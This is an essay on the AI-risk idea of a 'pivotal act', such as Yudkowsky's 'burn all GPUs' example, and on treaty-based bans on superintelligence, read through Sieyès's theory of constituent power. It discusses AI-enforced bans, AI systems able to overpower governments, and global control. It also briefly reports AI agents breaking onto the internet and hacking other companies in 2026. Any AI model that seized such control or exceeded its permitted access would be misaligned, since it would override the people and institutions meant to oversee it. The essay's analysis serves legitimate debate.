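# Pivotal Acts, Constituent Power and Law-Founding Violence

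## What a pivotal act is and why it raises the question of founding

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action, usually imagined as using a powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The term comes from a small research community around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and above all from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. People in that community think that an AI far more capable than humans would most likely kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods, and that once one developer can build such a system, others will soon be able to. On this view, someone has to stop the other developers, and in the best-known version of the idea, the actor does so without asking their permission.

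Political theorists have long argued about people who act on everyone's behalf without authorization, such as revolutionaries and founders of states. The French revolutionary Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, the German jurist Carl Schmitt, the critic Walter Benjamin and the political theorist Hannah Arendt each addressed part of this problem. None of them wrote about AI, and little published work connects them to pivotal acts, so any application of their ideas here is an inference.

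### The broad definition and the narrow one

Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts in 2015 as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. He marked the term as guarded, meaning that readers should not stretch it, because anyone with a favourite project can find some strained argument that the project helps save the world. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify.

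He used a deck of cards to show which acts count as pivotal. A dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. Each ace represents a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. A red ace means a good outcome, and a black ace means the end of the world. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome without being pivotal.

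At first, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers kept needing a separate word for the good events, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those that secure a win or make one far more likely. The forum writer Raemon, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the term's wider spread to a set of conversations that MIRI released in 2021, and complains that most people picked it up from context and now apply it to anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years.

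By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the term more specifically. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, the pivotal act is a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that a leading developer gains nothing lasting by merely holding back, because AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could. Building only weak, safe systems doesn't help either, because somebody else will build a strong one. So, on this argument, while few actors have the technology, one of them must use it to end the AI risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents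 it.

Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, and the conclusion depends heavily on the premise that no collective alternative is available.

His standard example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the graphics processing units used to train AI, though he says in the same place that he does not advocate it. He expects every act that would work to lie outside what people can propose in respectable politics, so he picked one that slightly overstates the power required, to illustrate the scale without proposing a plan. He also wanted to be frank, because he thinks vague proposals sound less frightening than they are. He gave this second reason in the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where the researcher Andrew Critch objects to seeking the whole change from a single agent.

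The broad definition also covers acts that override no one. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. That could turn a likely loss into a likely win, so it is pivotal on the broad definition. But the uploading by itself leaves other developers and governments free to act as before, so it founds nothing, though the researchers' sponsors might use the results to override others. The question of founding arises only with the narrow kind of act, which stops others, without their consent, from building dangerous AI. From here on, "pivotal act" has that narrow sense.

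### What the term's authors advocate now

In his 2022 argument, Yudkowsky wrote that if powerful actors all refrained together, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He saw little sign of such cooperation at the time, but MIRI has since made something close to it the centre of its work.

The change came in 2024, when MIRI reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI for a very long while. Its stated objective that year, which it called "Shut it Down", was to convince the major powers to end frontier development worldwide. It now calls for a "globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium" on superintelligence.

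MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty to show what this could look like. The full version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first and sit on an Executive Council that decides by unanimity. The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps); GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than ten times as many. States would move every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. The restrictions on chips and research target what Yudkowsky's exception required.

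The draft still provides for coercion. Article XII would let members act against any state or group credibly trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and similar measures and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military attacks. Members would have to explain such an attack publicly, limit the harm, stop once the targeted activity stops, and submit to the Council's review. So MIRI has changed its view of who should act, and by what procedure, more than its view of whether anyone may have to override the unwilling. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said in an interview for *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, that the two powers should treat AI chips like fissile material, and that a deal between them alone would be enough to keep any company or third country from going ahead.

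This position has moved nearer to ordinary politics since the summer of 2026, when, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, points to a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, which Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September, and to similar legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced in the United States. He also wants Washington and friendly governments to keep anyone, in any country, from building superintelligence, a goal that reaches well beyond the voters of any one country.

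### What a pivotal act is not

Arbital defines an existential catastrophe as an event that makes a large negative difference a billion years later, and a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference. Yudkowsky holds that any AI strong enough to carry out a pivotal act would also be strong enough to kill everybody, and someone who attempts the act may cause an existential catastrophe instead.

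The leaders of a coup take over the offices of an existing state, such as the presidency, the ministries and the command of the army, because they mean to govern through them. Someone who performed a pivotal act could leave every president and parliament in place and take away only their power to decide whether anyone may build advanced AI. That is much less than a coup takes from a single country, but it would apply to every country.

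Ordinary emergency measures rest on powers granted in advance. When a health minister closes schools in an epidemic, a legislature has already passed the statute that permits it, the closure expires, and a court can strike it down. Similarly, under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would last at most thirty days without the Council's approval. Nobody has granted a lone developer the power to disable other people's computers, and no institution is in place to review the developer's actions.

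### Three test cases

In the *single strike*, a version of the GPU example, a developer disables the world's advanced AI chips once and then disbands. Nobody remains to give orders, so there is nobody to obey or overthrow. A commenter on Critch's essay *Pivotal act intentions* objects that such a strike would not be pivotal, since people would build new chips unless something prevented them. Even if that is right, the case is useful because it separates the use of force from any rule that might follow it.

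In the *standing ban*, the developer keeps a system that detects and stops every later attempt to build dangerous AI. It might interfere in nothing else. Arbital lists preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, but lists a "unified world government" that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline one. The standing ban makes this distinction hard to maintain, because it is hard to see how anybody could prevent hostile superintelligences for decades without coming to resemble such a government, at least on this one subject.

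In the *coalition ban*, several states enforce the same ban by treaty, including against states that have not joined. MIRI's draft is the closest real model, and Abecassis, one of its authors, describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition". The governments in the coalition have recognised authority over their own citizens but not over a state that never signed. That state's relation to the coalition is much like everyone's relation to the developer in the standing ban.

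### Legality, justification and legitimacy

Legality is conformity to existing law. Justification is having good enough reasons for an act. Legitimacy is the right to rule or to decide for others. People often use these words interchangeably, which quickly leads to mistakes in arguments about pivotal acts.

Suppose a woman's ceiling starts to drip while the tenant above her is on holiday. She breaks his lock and turns off the tap. If the local law makes no exception for emergencies, she has acted illegally, but she was justified. Now suppose she fits a new lock, keeps the key and lets herself in every week to check the taps, because the tenant really is careless. Her reasons may still be decent, but he never gave her the right to decide who enters his flat, and most people would say that a good record of preventing floods doesn't give it to her either. If the building's manager then lists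 her as an authorised keyholder by mistake, her visits become legal, but she has no more right to decide who enters his flat than she had before.

A single strike is like breaking a lock, and a standing ban is like keeping the key. Averting human extinction would be about as strong a justification as anyone could offer for anything, but it would leave open whether the person who averted it may go on deciding for everyone else.

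Defenders of a pivotal act can fairly reply that the people they would stop don't have the public's consent either. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive, who said of the AI companies' race during a MIRI campaign in 2026 that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". That is a good reason to deny the companies any right to impose the risk, and it helps to justify stopping them. But it does not establish who should stop them, or who should hold the power afterwards.

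### Suspending an order or founding one

Constituent power is the power to make a constitution. Constituted powers, such as those of a parliament or a court, exist under a constitution and are limited by it. Sieyès gave this distinction its classic form. The sovereign is whoever has the final say in a political order. A pivotal act raises two questions. Does it only suspend the existing order for a time, or does it found a new one with a new sovereign? And what, if anything, could make it legitimate afterward?

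The answer to the first question affects how anyone could answer the second. If the act only suspends the order, the old institutions come back and can judge the actor by the law the act broke, so a court can try the developer or a parliament can grant a pardon. If it founds a new order, those institutions no longer have the final say on the matter in dispute, and their approval may mean little because they could not have enforced a refusal. The single strike looks like a suspension, because the developer leaves and the world's governments are free to decide about AI again. But they are then also free to rebuild, which would bring back the danger that justified the strike.

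## Whether a single act can end the danger without a lasting ruler

After a single strike, any government could order new chips. A developer who wanted to keep the danger from returning would have to deal with those chips too. The argument for a new kind of ruler starts from this need and has four steps.

1. People can rebuild destroyed chips, so destroying them does not by itself end the AI risk period.
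2. Preventing the rebuilding takes a lasting power to detect new chips and stop their use.
3. That power has to hold against states, because states have the money and the motive to rebuild.
4. Whoever holds such a power has the final say on at least one matter.

Therefore, a pivotal act that works creates a sovereign.

In 2022, readers of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate takes place, discussed nearly the same problem in the comments on the first of Critch's two essays criticising pivotal acts. One reader had never understood what the team was supposed to do after melting the chips. The reader argued that every government on Earth would treat the team as an enemy, so the team would need an AI that could defeat all their armies. To keep society from collapsing, the team would then probably have to become the government itself, or take over or persuade the existing ones.

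A defender of pivotal acts agreed that a strike alone would not be enough, but doubted that the team would need military strength. The defender suggested that AI-driven propaganda might keep governments from getting angry, or that autonomous machines might keep destroying chips and do little else. The sceptic answered that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a chip, and that propaganda on such a scale was just another form of takeover. In the sceptic's view, no such act could succeed unless the developer's team ended up governing the world with its AI.

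The sceptic's complaint was technical. Pivotal acts are supposed to be attractive because a developer could perform one with an AI that is only partly aligned, whereas an AI that could safely run the world would be about as hard to build as a fully aligned one. The political conclusion depends on all four steps.

### Rebuilding, and a device with nobody behind it

Yudkowsky accepts that destruction alone is not enough. In a comment explaining what sort of intervention would save the world, he included preventing new clusters of chips, as well as "the reaction of existing political entities" and of the interest groups that would try to stop the actor or rebuild in secret. So his idea of burning the GPUs is much closer to a standing ban than to a single strike.

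A strike might give governments enough time to agree on something better. One reader of *AGI Ruin* expected instead that people would call it terrorism, the police would jail whoever did it, the factories would start up again, and AI safety would become a taboo subject. Nobody has evidence either way. Even if the delay turned out well, the strike would not have ended the AI risk period, because the outcome would have depended on what governments did next.

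The need for a lasting power is easier to question, because a machine might prevent the danger by itself. A minefield keeps people out of a valley long after the army that laid it leaves, but we would not call it the valley's ruler. Similarly, a developer might release a device that disables every large new chip cluster, then permanently disband.

Mines can stay the same because feet do, but chips change. In the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one participant considered the options for an automatic system that detects rogue AI. If the system is crude and quick to act, it shuts down every computer. If it is crude and slow to act, it misses the rogue AI. If it is precise and never changes, its makers must have got a very hard task right without seeing the AI it would later face. If it is precise because people keep updating it, it depends on those people.

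The participant was worried about security, since a rogue AI could attack the update writers. The comment doesn't discuss politics, but one can infer a political problem from the same options. Whoever writes the updates decides what the world may build, and so holds the lasting power that the device was meant to make unnecessary. A device that adapted by itself would not need update writers, but it would give an AI the final say.

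Another LessWrong comment described such machines as suspending AI development indefinitely "pending an unlock", which means that somebody can lift the ban. If nobody can, the judgment the developer made on the day of release binds people for as long as the device works, and they have no way to revise it. The developer would be an unusual sovereign, since it would decide only once, but everybody else would still have no say.

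Lasting enforcement does not strictly require a lasting ruler. But a developer who leaves no ruler behind has to get the rule right for chips that nobody has designed yet, and few people would risk the world's safety on that.

### Governments that agree and governments that refuse

A developer would need no power against states if it could persuade them. If an AI manipulates them into agreeing, the sceptic on LessWrong seems right that this amounts to taking over, because consent obtained that way is not valid. But if the developer honestly shows ministers what its system can do until they ban the technology themselves, it has not overridden anyone. This case avoids the conclusion only because it no longer involves a pivotal act in the narrow sense.

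Honest persuasion also has to reach nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for matching today's best models, and the researchers say it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. They expect most countries to join a ban led by the two powers, with sanctions for those that are reluctant, and they want the coalition to be able to suppress any dangerous development that remains.

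Governments also change their minds. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during those months the treaty's governing bodies may ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. Withdrawal therefore doesn't really free a state from the ban. That provision makes sense if the danger is what MIRI thinks it is, and it makes a government's consent more like joining a federation than making a promise between equals.

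One defender of pivotal acts on LessWrong thought it plausible that the whole world would yield for ten years or so after an overwhelming display of force. He said there were historical cases of great powers avoiding conflict in this way, but named none. Even if he is right, governments that yield to force are submitting to a power that can prevail over states, which is all the argument requires.

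### The final say on one subject

The step from having the final say on one matter to being sovereign is the weakest of the four. AI is only one of the matters a political order must decide, and international law already has bodies whose supremacy is limited in this way.

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, and its decisions bind every member state. Few people call it the world's sovereign. It has no army, so it relies on its members to carry out its decisions, and any of the five permanent members can veto a measure against itself. Nuclear safeguards are weaker still. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiates the details of inspection with each country separately. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear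 weapons.

The world has lived with those failures, but if the people who want an AI ban are right, it could not live with even one failure of the ban. An earlier version of MIRI's proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, lists the same four countries. It treats a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. It would therefore deny non-members any unsupervised chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence, and require members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-member states.

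The comparison seems to depend mainly on whether a determined state can defy the enforcer and get away with it. The Security Council and the nuclear inspectors fall short of sovereignty largely because a state can do this to them. An enforcer of an AI ban would have failed at its only task if a state did the same.

AI is also hard to define. The drafters admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers, which nobody means to ban, but a narrow one would invite researchers to invent new methods that fall outside it. So someone has to keep deciding what counts as dangerous AI. German constitutional lawyers call the power to decide the extent of one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, and they usually treat it as a mark of sovereignty. A body that can change the definition of AI has some of this power, and it might be a considerable amount, since hospitals, armies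 and banks all run on computers.

A private developer would be under even less restraint, because its means of enforcement would probably work on other targets too. When a reader asked whether the nearest authority would arrest the team, Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm on Earth could probably melt other things, or threaten to, without much extra difficulty. He added that he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into that position in anything like the current world, even with the alignment problem solved.

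The argument therefore holds in a weaker form for the standing ban, because the developer would have the final say about AI and about what counts as AI. Whether this makes the developer a sovereign in the full sense depends partly on whether it would limit itself to AI, and nobody outside the team could force it to. The argument fails for the single strike, because the developer keeps no power.

### Critch's alternative

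Critch thinks the reasoning goes wrong much earlier, when it assumes that a developer has to end the danger. In *Pivotal act intentions* (April 2022), he accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely lets every other project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he would replace "the group lets" with "the world lets". He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted that such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

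He also objects that merely planning such an act does harm, even if nobody carries it out. A company that means to shut down its rivals by force must hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and those people will be bad at working with other institutions. As the team grows, its members will suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Staff will also leave and talk, and rival companies will learn that this one is willing to invade their property. Those rivals will fear for their own safety and race harder with less care.

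Critch thinks humanity should have the means to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he rejects the idea that AI developers should plan to build those means. His examples of an emergency include "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". So he too accepts that the power to stop dangerous AI may need to be effective against a state, and his disagreement is about who should have it.

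The replies mostly attacked his hopes for regulation. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Critch also posted the essay, asked what use it was to call this the UN's job without a way to make the UN care. On LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Everybody understands what a plague is, and scientists had demonstrated the frightening capabilities, but governments had still not banned the work. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned first, since that should be vastly simpler than regulating AI, before they discussed the matter further.

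Critch answered that Wentworth had left out the fear and racing that preparing for the act would cause. Wentworth replied that, even counting them, aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely by several orders of magnitude. He gave no calculation, though their disagreement depends mostly on the size of that number. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a middle course, in which nobody founds a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to end up able to perform one should do so. He thought this need not start a race, because good people would be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. But each developer would judge its own goodness, and developers may disagree about which of their rivals are good.

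### Who would run the enforcement network

Two months later, Critch set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world in which humanity is on a much safer path. One actor can bring it about through a pivotal act, or many actors can do so through a pivotal process.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which would make the whole internet far more secure and use a distributed network of devices to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it in their own jurisdictions. Critch thinks the process is safer, because the change happens piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody sets off alarms by trying to change the whole world alone. He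 does not claim that humanity will manage it, and he asks readers to assume that the example would work.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the devices would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would inflict on countries that did not want to submit their computers. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said nobody could judge whether the proposal was any less frightening than burning GPUs until Critch filled in such details. Another commenter raised a narrower version of the problem, asking what would happen if the system were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

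I think this objection is half right. "Dictatorship" implies a single operator, and Critch had defined the process so that there isn't one. If each country runs the devices on its own territory under its own laws, no government loses its final say. But the essay doesn't answer the question about countries that refuse to install the devices. Either such a country can build what it likes, which leaves a hole in the immune system, or the participating countries stop it by force, which gives them the kind of power over it that a lone developer would have over everyone.

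Other commenters defended looking for acts as well as processes. One worried that a process with many steps and participants obscures which part of the plan is supposed to save the world, and that design by committee would delay the careful projects most. This commenter also distinguished a choice less likely to *cause* a disaster from one less likely to be *followed by* a disaster. Someone who refuses every pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster but still leave the world to somebody less scrupulous. A critic replied that the word "act" makes people focus on sudden, dramatic interventions, and that the underlying disagreement is whether many small changes can add up to a smooth change of course.

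Both sides are worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom allows that it could be a democratic world republic, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

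By this definition, the standing ban falls short of a singleton. The developer can defeat challenges on the one subject it cares about, but it levies no taxes and draws no borders. A successful pivotal process might come just as close to being a singleton. If every state enforces the same ban and none can leave it, the states together form a supreme authority on AI. Spreading the work over many institutions prevents one actor from seizing control during the process, but it doesn't determine what sort of authority exists at the end.

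### How far governments have got

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI later drafted two treaties, which differ most in who makes the decisions. The earlier one has a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected seats. The council decides most questions by simple majority, so a great power could be outvoted. The later one requires the United States and China to agree on every decision.

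Scher and colleagues say that this reflects geopolitical realities and keeps the agreement easy to change. It also means that the council can never act against either of the two without that state's consent, and that every other state is subject to rules it has no vote on unless the two admit it. They concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think less than the present course does, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

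MIRI has also sketched a path to the treaty. In the first stage, the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own AI chips. Next, senior officials set up secure channels, disclose what their most consequential systems can do, and warn each other of major training runs. Once these steps are done, the two sides negotiate limits that each can verify, and then bring in other countries and work on the holdouts. These stages give a rough way to measure what happened in autumn 2026.

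In September, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, the US and China announced talks that the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to AI rather than super intelligence. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

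The November meetings added a little. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said beforehand that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved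 in military decisions that use AI.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a more ambitious outcome, in which the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It would be rash to rely heavily on this one report.

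The incident channel is one piece of the second stage of MIRI's path, and sharing test methods might become another. The rest is missing. Exchanging views doesn't limit anyone's training runs, and the rivalry that a ban would have to overcome remains strong. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remain. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

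This is a partial test of Critch's prediction that alarming demonstrations would get outsiders involved. The September announcement came after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, so governments did respond, but so far they have agreed mainly to keep talking. In Critch's favor, hardly anyone in 2022 expected the two powers to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, but his critics can point out that the AI companies have not stopped.

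In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a good future reached through international coordination at roughly 25 to 30%. In that future, governments enforce their agreements with verification built into hardware. They also need democratic procedures for deciding what values superintelligent systems should have, because Kokotajlo expects a handful of them to effectively control everything, including the armies.

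## Sieyès and the question of who may make a constitution

Whoever writes the rules of a lasting ban on advanced AI comes very close to making a constitution, even if only for one subject. In a pamphlet that grew out of a quarrel about voting, Sieyès asked who has the right to make a constitution.

In 1788 Louis XVI of France was running out of money and agreed to call the Estates-General, an assembly that had last met in 1614. It had three orders: the clergy, the nobility, and the Third Estate, which was everyone else. In September the high court of Paris declared that the assembly must meet in its ancient form. Each order would then deliberate separately and cast one vote, so two orders with about 200,000 members between them could always defeat a third with about 25 million. Defenders of this arrangement said it was part of the French constitution.

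Sieyès, a priest who had long resented the nobility's privileges, answered the nobles in *What Is the Third Estate?*, published in January 1789. An English translation appears in *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), a collection of his writings edited by Oliver Lembcke and Florian Weber.

### Why a government cannot rewrite its own foundations

Sieyès imagines a political society forming in three stages. First, separate individuals want to unite, and this wish already makes them a nation. Next, they discuss their common needs and act on a common will. Finally, they become too numerous and scattered to meet, so they entrust a few people with exercising part of that will. The community keeps the right to decide and lends out only as much power as good order requires.

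The few therefore cannot change the terms on which the many lend them power. If a club lets its treasurer spend up to £500, she can't raise the limit to £5,000, because the limit is part of the job the members gave her. A legislature is in the same position because, in Sieyès's terms, the many lend it constituted power but keep the constituent power themselves.

His second argument is about the voting dispute. If the orders disagree about whether each has a veto, they can't settle this by voting, because they disagree about how votes count. Somebody outside the dispute has to judge it, and Sieyès thinks only the nation can.

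He also denies that a constitution can bind the nation. No one existed before the nation to give it a form. He argues that the nation cannot bind itself either, because anyone who makes a promise to himself can release himself from it. Trying would also be dangerous, since a tyrant who succeeded only for a moment could fix the procedures so tightly that the people could never again express their will. The nation may therefore change its constitution at any time and by any procedure.

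The argument about promises is weaker than it looks, because a nation is made up of many people, and a rule that makes a constitution hard to change often protects some of them against the rest. When the majority drops such a rule, the people it protected have not released the majority from its promise. The argument about tyranny is stronger, and by inference it applies to a developer that releases an enforcement device nobody can update.

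The doctrine still matters in court. In *The Concept of Constituent Power*, the legal theorist Martin Loughlin recounts a 1999 Venezuelan case. The government wanted a referendum on whether to call a constituent assembly, although the constitution gave the power of amendment to the legislature. The supreme court held that the amendment rule applied only to the government, and that the people could change the constitution by other means.

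Sieyès frees only the nation and those it has sent from set procedure. This seems to limit how far a defender of pivotal acts can use his line that "reality is everything, the form is nothing" to argue that a developer need not wait for anybody's procedure. He says he is describing a voluntary association and not "brigandage or domination", and he places natural law above the nation. Schmitt later built on the claim that the nation needs no form, but Lembcke and Weber object that Sieyès's nation gives its representatives many powers without making them omnipotent. Arendt objected that Sieyès drew both power and law from the same will.

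### Representatives for one task

Because twenty-five million people cannot meet in one place, Sieyès wants the nation to settle a constitutional dispute through "extraordinary representatives", deputies with a special mandate for that task. France's roughly 40,000 parishes would elect the first deputies in groups of twenty or thirty parishes, and the provinces would then send representatives to Paris in proportion to their number of citizens, without regard to rank. These representatives could meet and debate however they liked, just as the whole nation could if it were small enough to assemble.

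In return, they serve for one purpose and a limited time. Sieyès would also have kept them out of the legislature they designed, because he feared they would favor the body they were about to join. The standing ban breaks this rule, since even a well-intentioned developer would write the ban and then enforce it and judge the complaints.

Sieyès applied the same reasoning to Britain, where George III had gone mad in November 1788. The prime minister, Pitt, wanted Parliament to appoint a regent with limited powers. His opponent Fox held that the Prince of Wales took over automatically, with full powers. Sieyès thought both were wrong, because the law did not cover the case and Parliament could not legislate without a king able to consent. Only extraordinary representatives could decide, though he admitted that nobody in Britain would call them. This is the closest of his examples to an emergency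 that existing institutions cannot resolve, and he does not let the person best placed to act settle it.

Sieyès expected readers to object that his method would take too long, and he answered that it would take no longer than the government's string of failed expedients. That is a fair reply in a tax crisis, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks an AI may kill everyone next month, because the nation has to survive while it waits for its deputies. Such a person may be justified in acting at once, but nothing in Sieyès's argument gives them the right to make the rules that follow.

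Sieyès is much more generous about who may call the deputies together. Calling them, in his sense, means only announcing the need and naming a meeting place, and when the country's survival is at stake he asks who does *not* have that right. The king cannot decide on the constitution, but he can bring the decision about. This suggests that a developer with a dangerous system could publish the evidence and urge everybody to send representatives, who would then make the decision. This resembles Critch's proposal that AI companies show alarming systems to outsiders.

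### June and July 1789

Sieyès offered the Third Estate two courses. It could cautiously call for extraordinary representatives and take no final decisions until the nation had judged, or it could boldly meet alone as the National Assembly and speak for the whole country. He defended the bolder course by calculating that each Third Estate deputy would represent about 50,000 people, so all the priests and nobles in France would count for four deputies. If the assembly required a majority of half plus five, its decisions would stand even if every priest and noble had voted no.

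He called the cautious course the more straightforward and the more dignified. The deputies, with Sieyès now among them, took the bold one.

The voters had sent the deputies to Versailles with instructions. Each district had drawn up a list of grievances, and many noble deputies had been told to vote only as a separate order. Many of the lists asked for a constitution, but nobody had elected the deputies as extraordinary representatives in Sieyès's sense.

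The assembly opened in May and immediately stalled over whether the orders would meet together. On 10 June the Third Estate began checking the credentials of all deputies and invited the other orders to join in, but only a few of the lower clergy came. On 17 June the meeting voted 490 to 90 to call itself the National Assembly. That day it also declared existing taxes illegal, because the nation had never consented to them, but authorised their collection for as long as it remained in session. Three days later, finding their hall locked, the deputies gathered in an indoor tennis court and swore not to separate until France had a constitution.

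On 23 June the king declared the Assembly's decisions void. He also annulled the deputies' binding instructions, since these stood in the way of the compromise he wanted. The Third Estate refused to leave, and four days later he told the remaining nobles and clergy to join it. In early July Talleyrand, then a bishop, moved that the Assembly annul binding instructions. On 8 July it decided there was nothing to discuss, because it had already settled its principles, and neither protests nor absent deputies could halt its work. The next day it began to call itself the Constituent Assembly.

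By the pamphlet's strict standard, a constituted body had just changed the terms of its own delegation. Sieyès did allow that a nation may give its ordinary representatives a new mandate, but the voters had not done so beforehand. The Assembly's claim therefore depended heavily on whether they would accept it.

### What the deputies had and a developer lacks

Although the National Assembly also acted without permission, its case is not comparable to an AI developer's, most obviously because voters had chosen the deputies. The elections were crude. Most women could not take part, and the men of the Third Estate usually had to be at least 25, pay tax and vote in several stages. Still, a peasant had some say in who spoke for his district, whereas no electorate has chosen an AI company's board to speak for anybody.

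Each deputy also had a defined constituency, so it was possible to count how many people the Assembly represented. Sieyès thought it outrageous that one privileged person could cancel the wills of more than a hundred others. If a developer with a thousand staff imposed a ban on the world, each employee would override about eight million people.

The Assembly debated in public. Spectators attended and newspapers reported the speeches, so anyone could learn that ninety deputies had voted against the new name. A developer planning a pivotal act would have strong reasons to keep it secret, because governments would stop it if they knew. Sieyès assumed that a nation would know about any mandate it had given.

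The most important difference is that the French could have disowned their deputies, whereas a system that finds and disables AI chips works just as well if everyone opposes it. The Assembly had no army, and the king was moving troops towards Paris. Its implied threat to end taxation mattered only if taxpayers would actually refuse to pay. Some nobles did go back to their voters for new instructions. If the districts had repudiated the other deputies, the Constituent Assembly would have had no means of enforcing its decisions.

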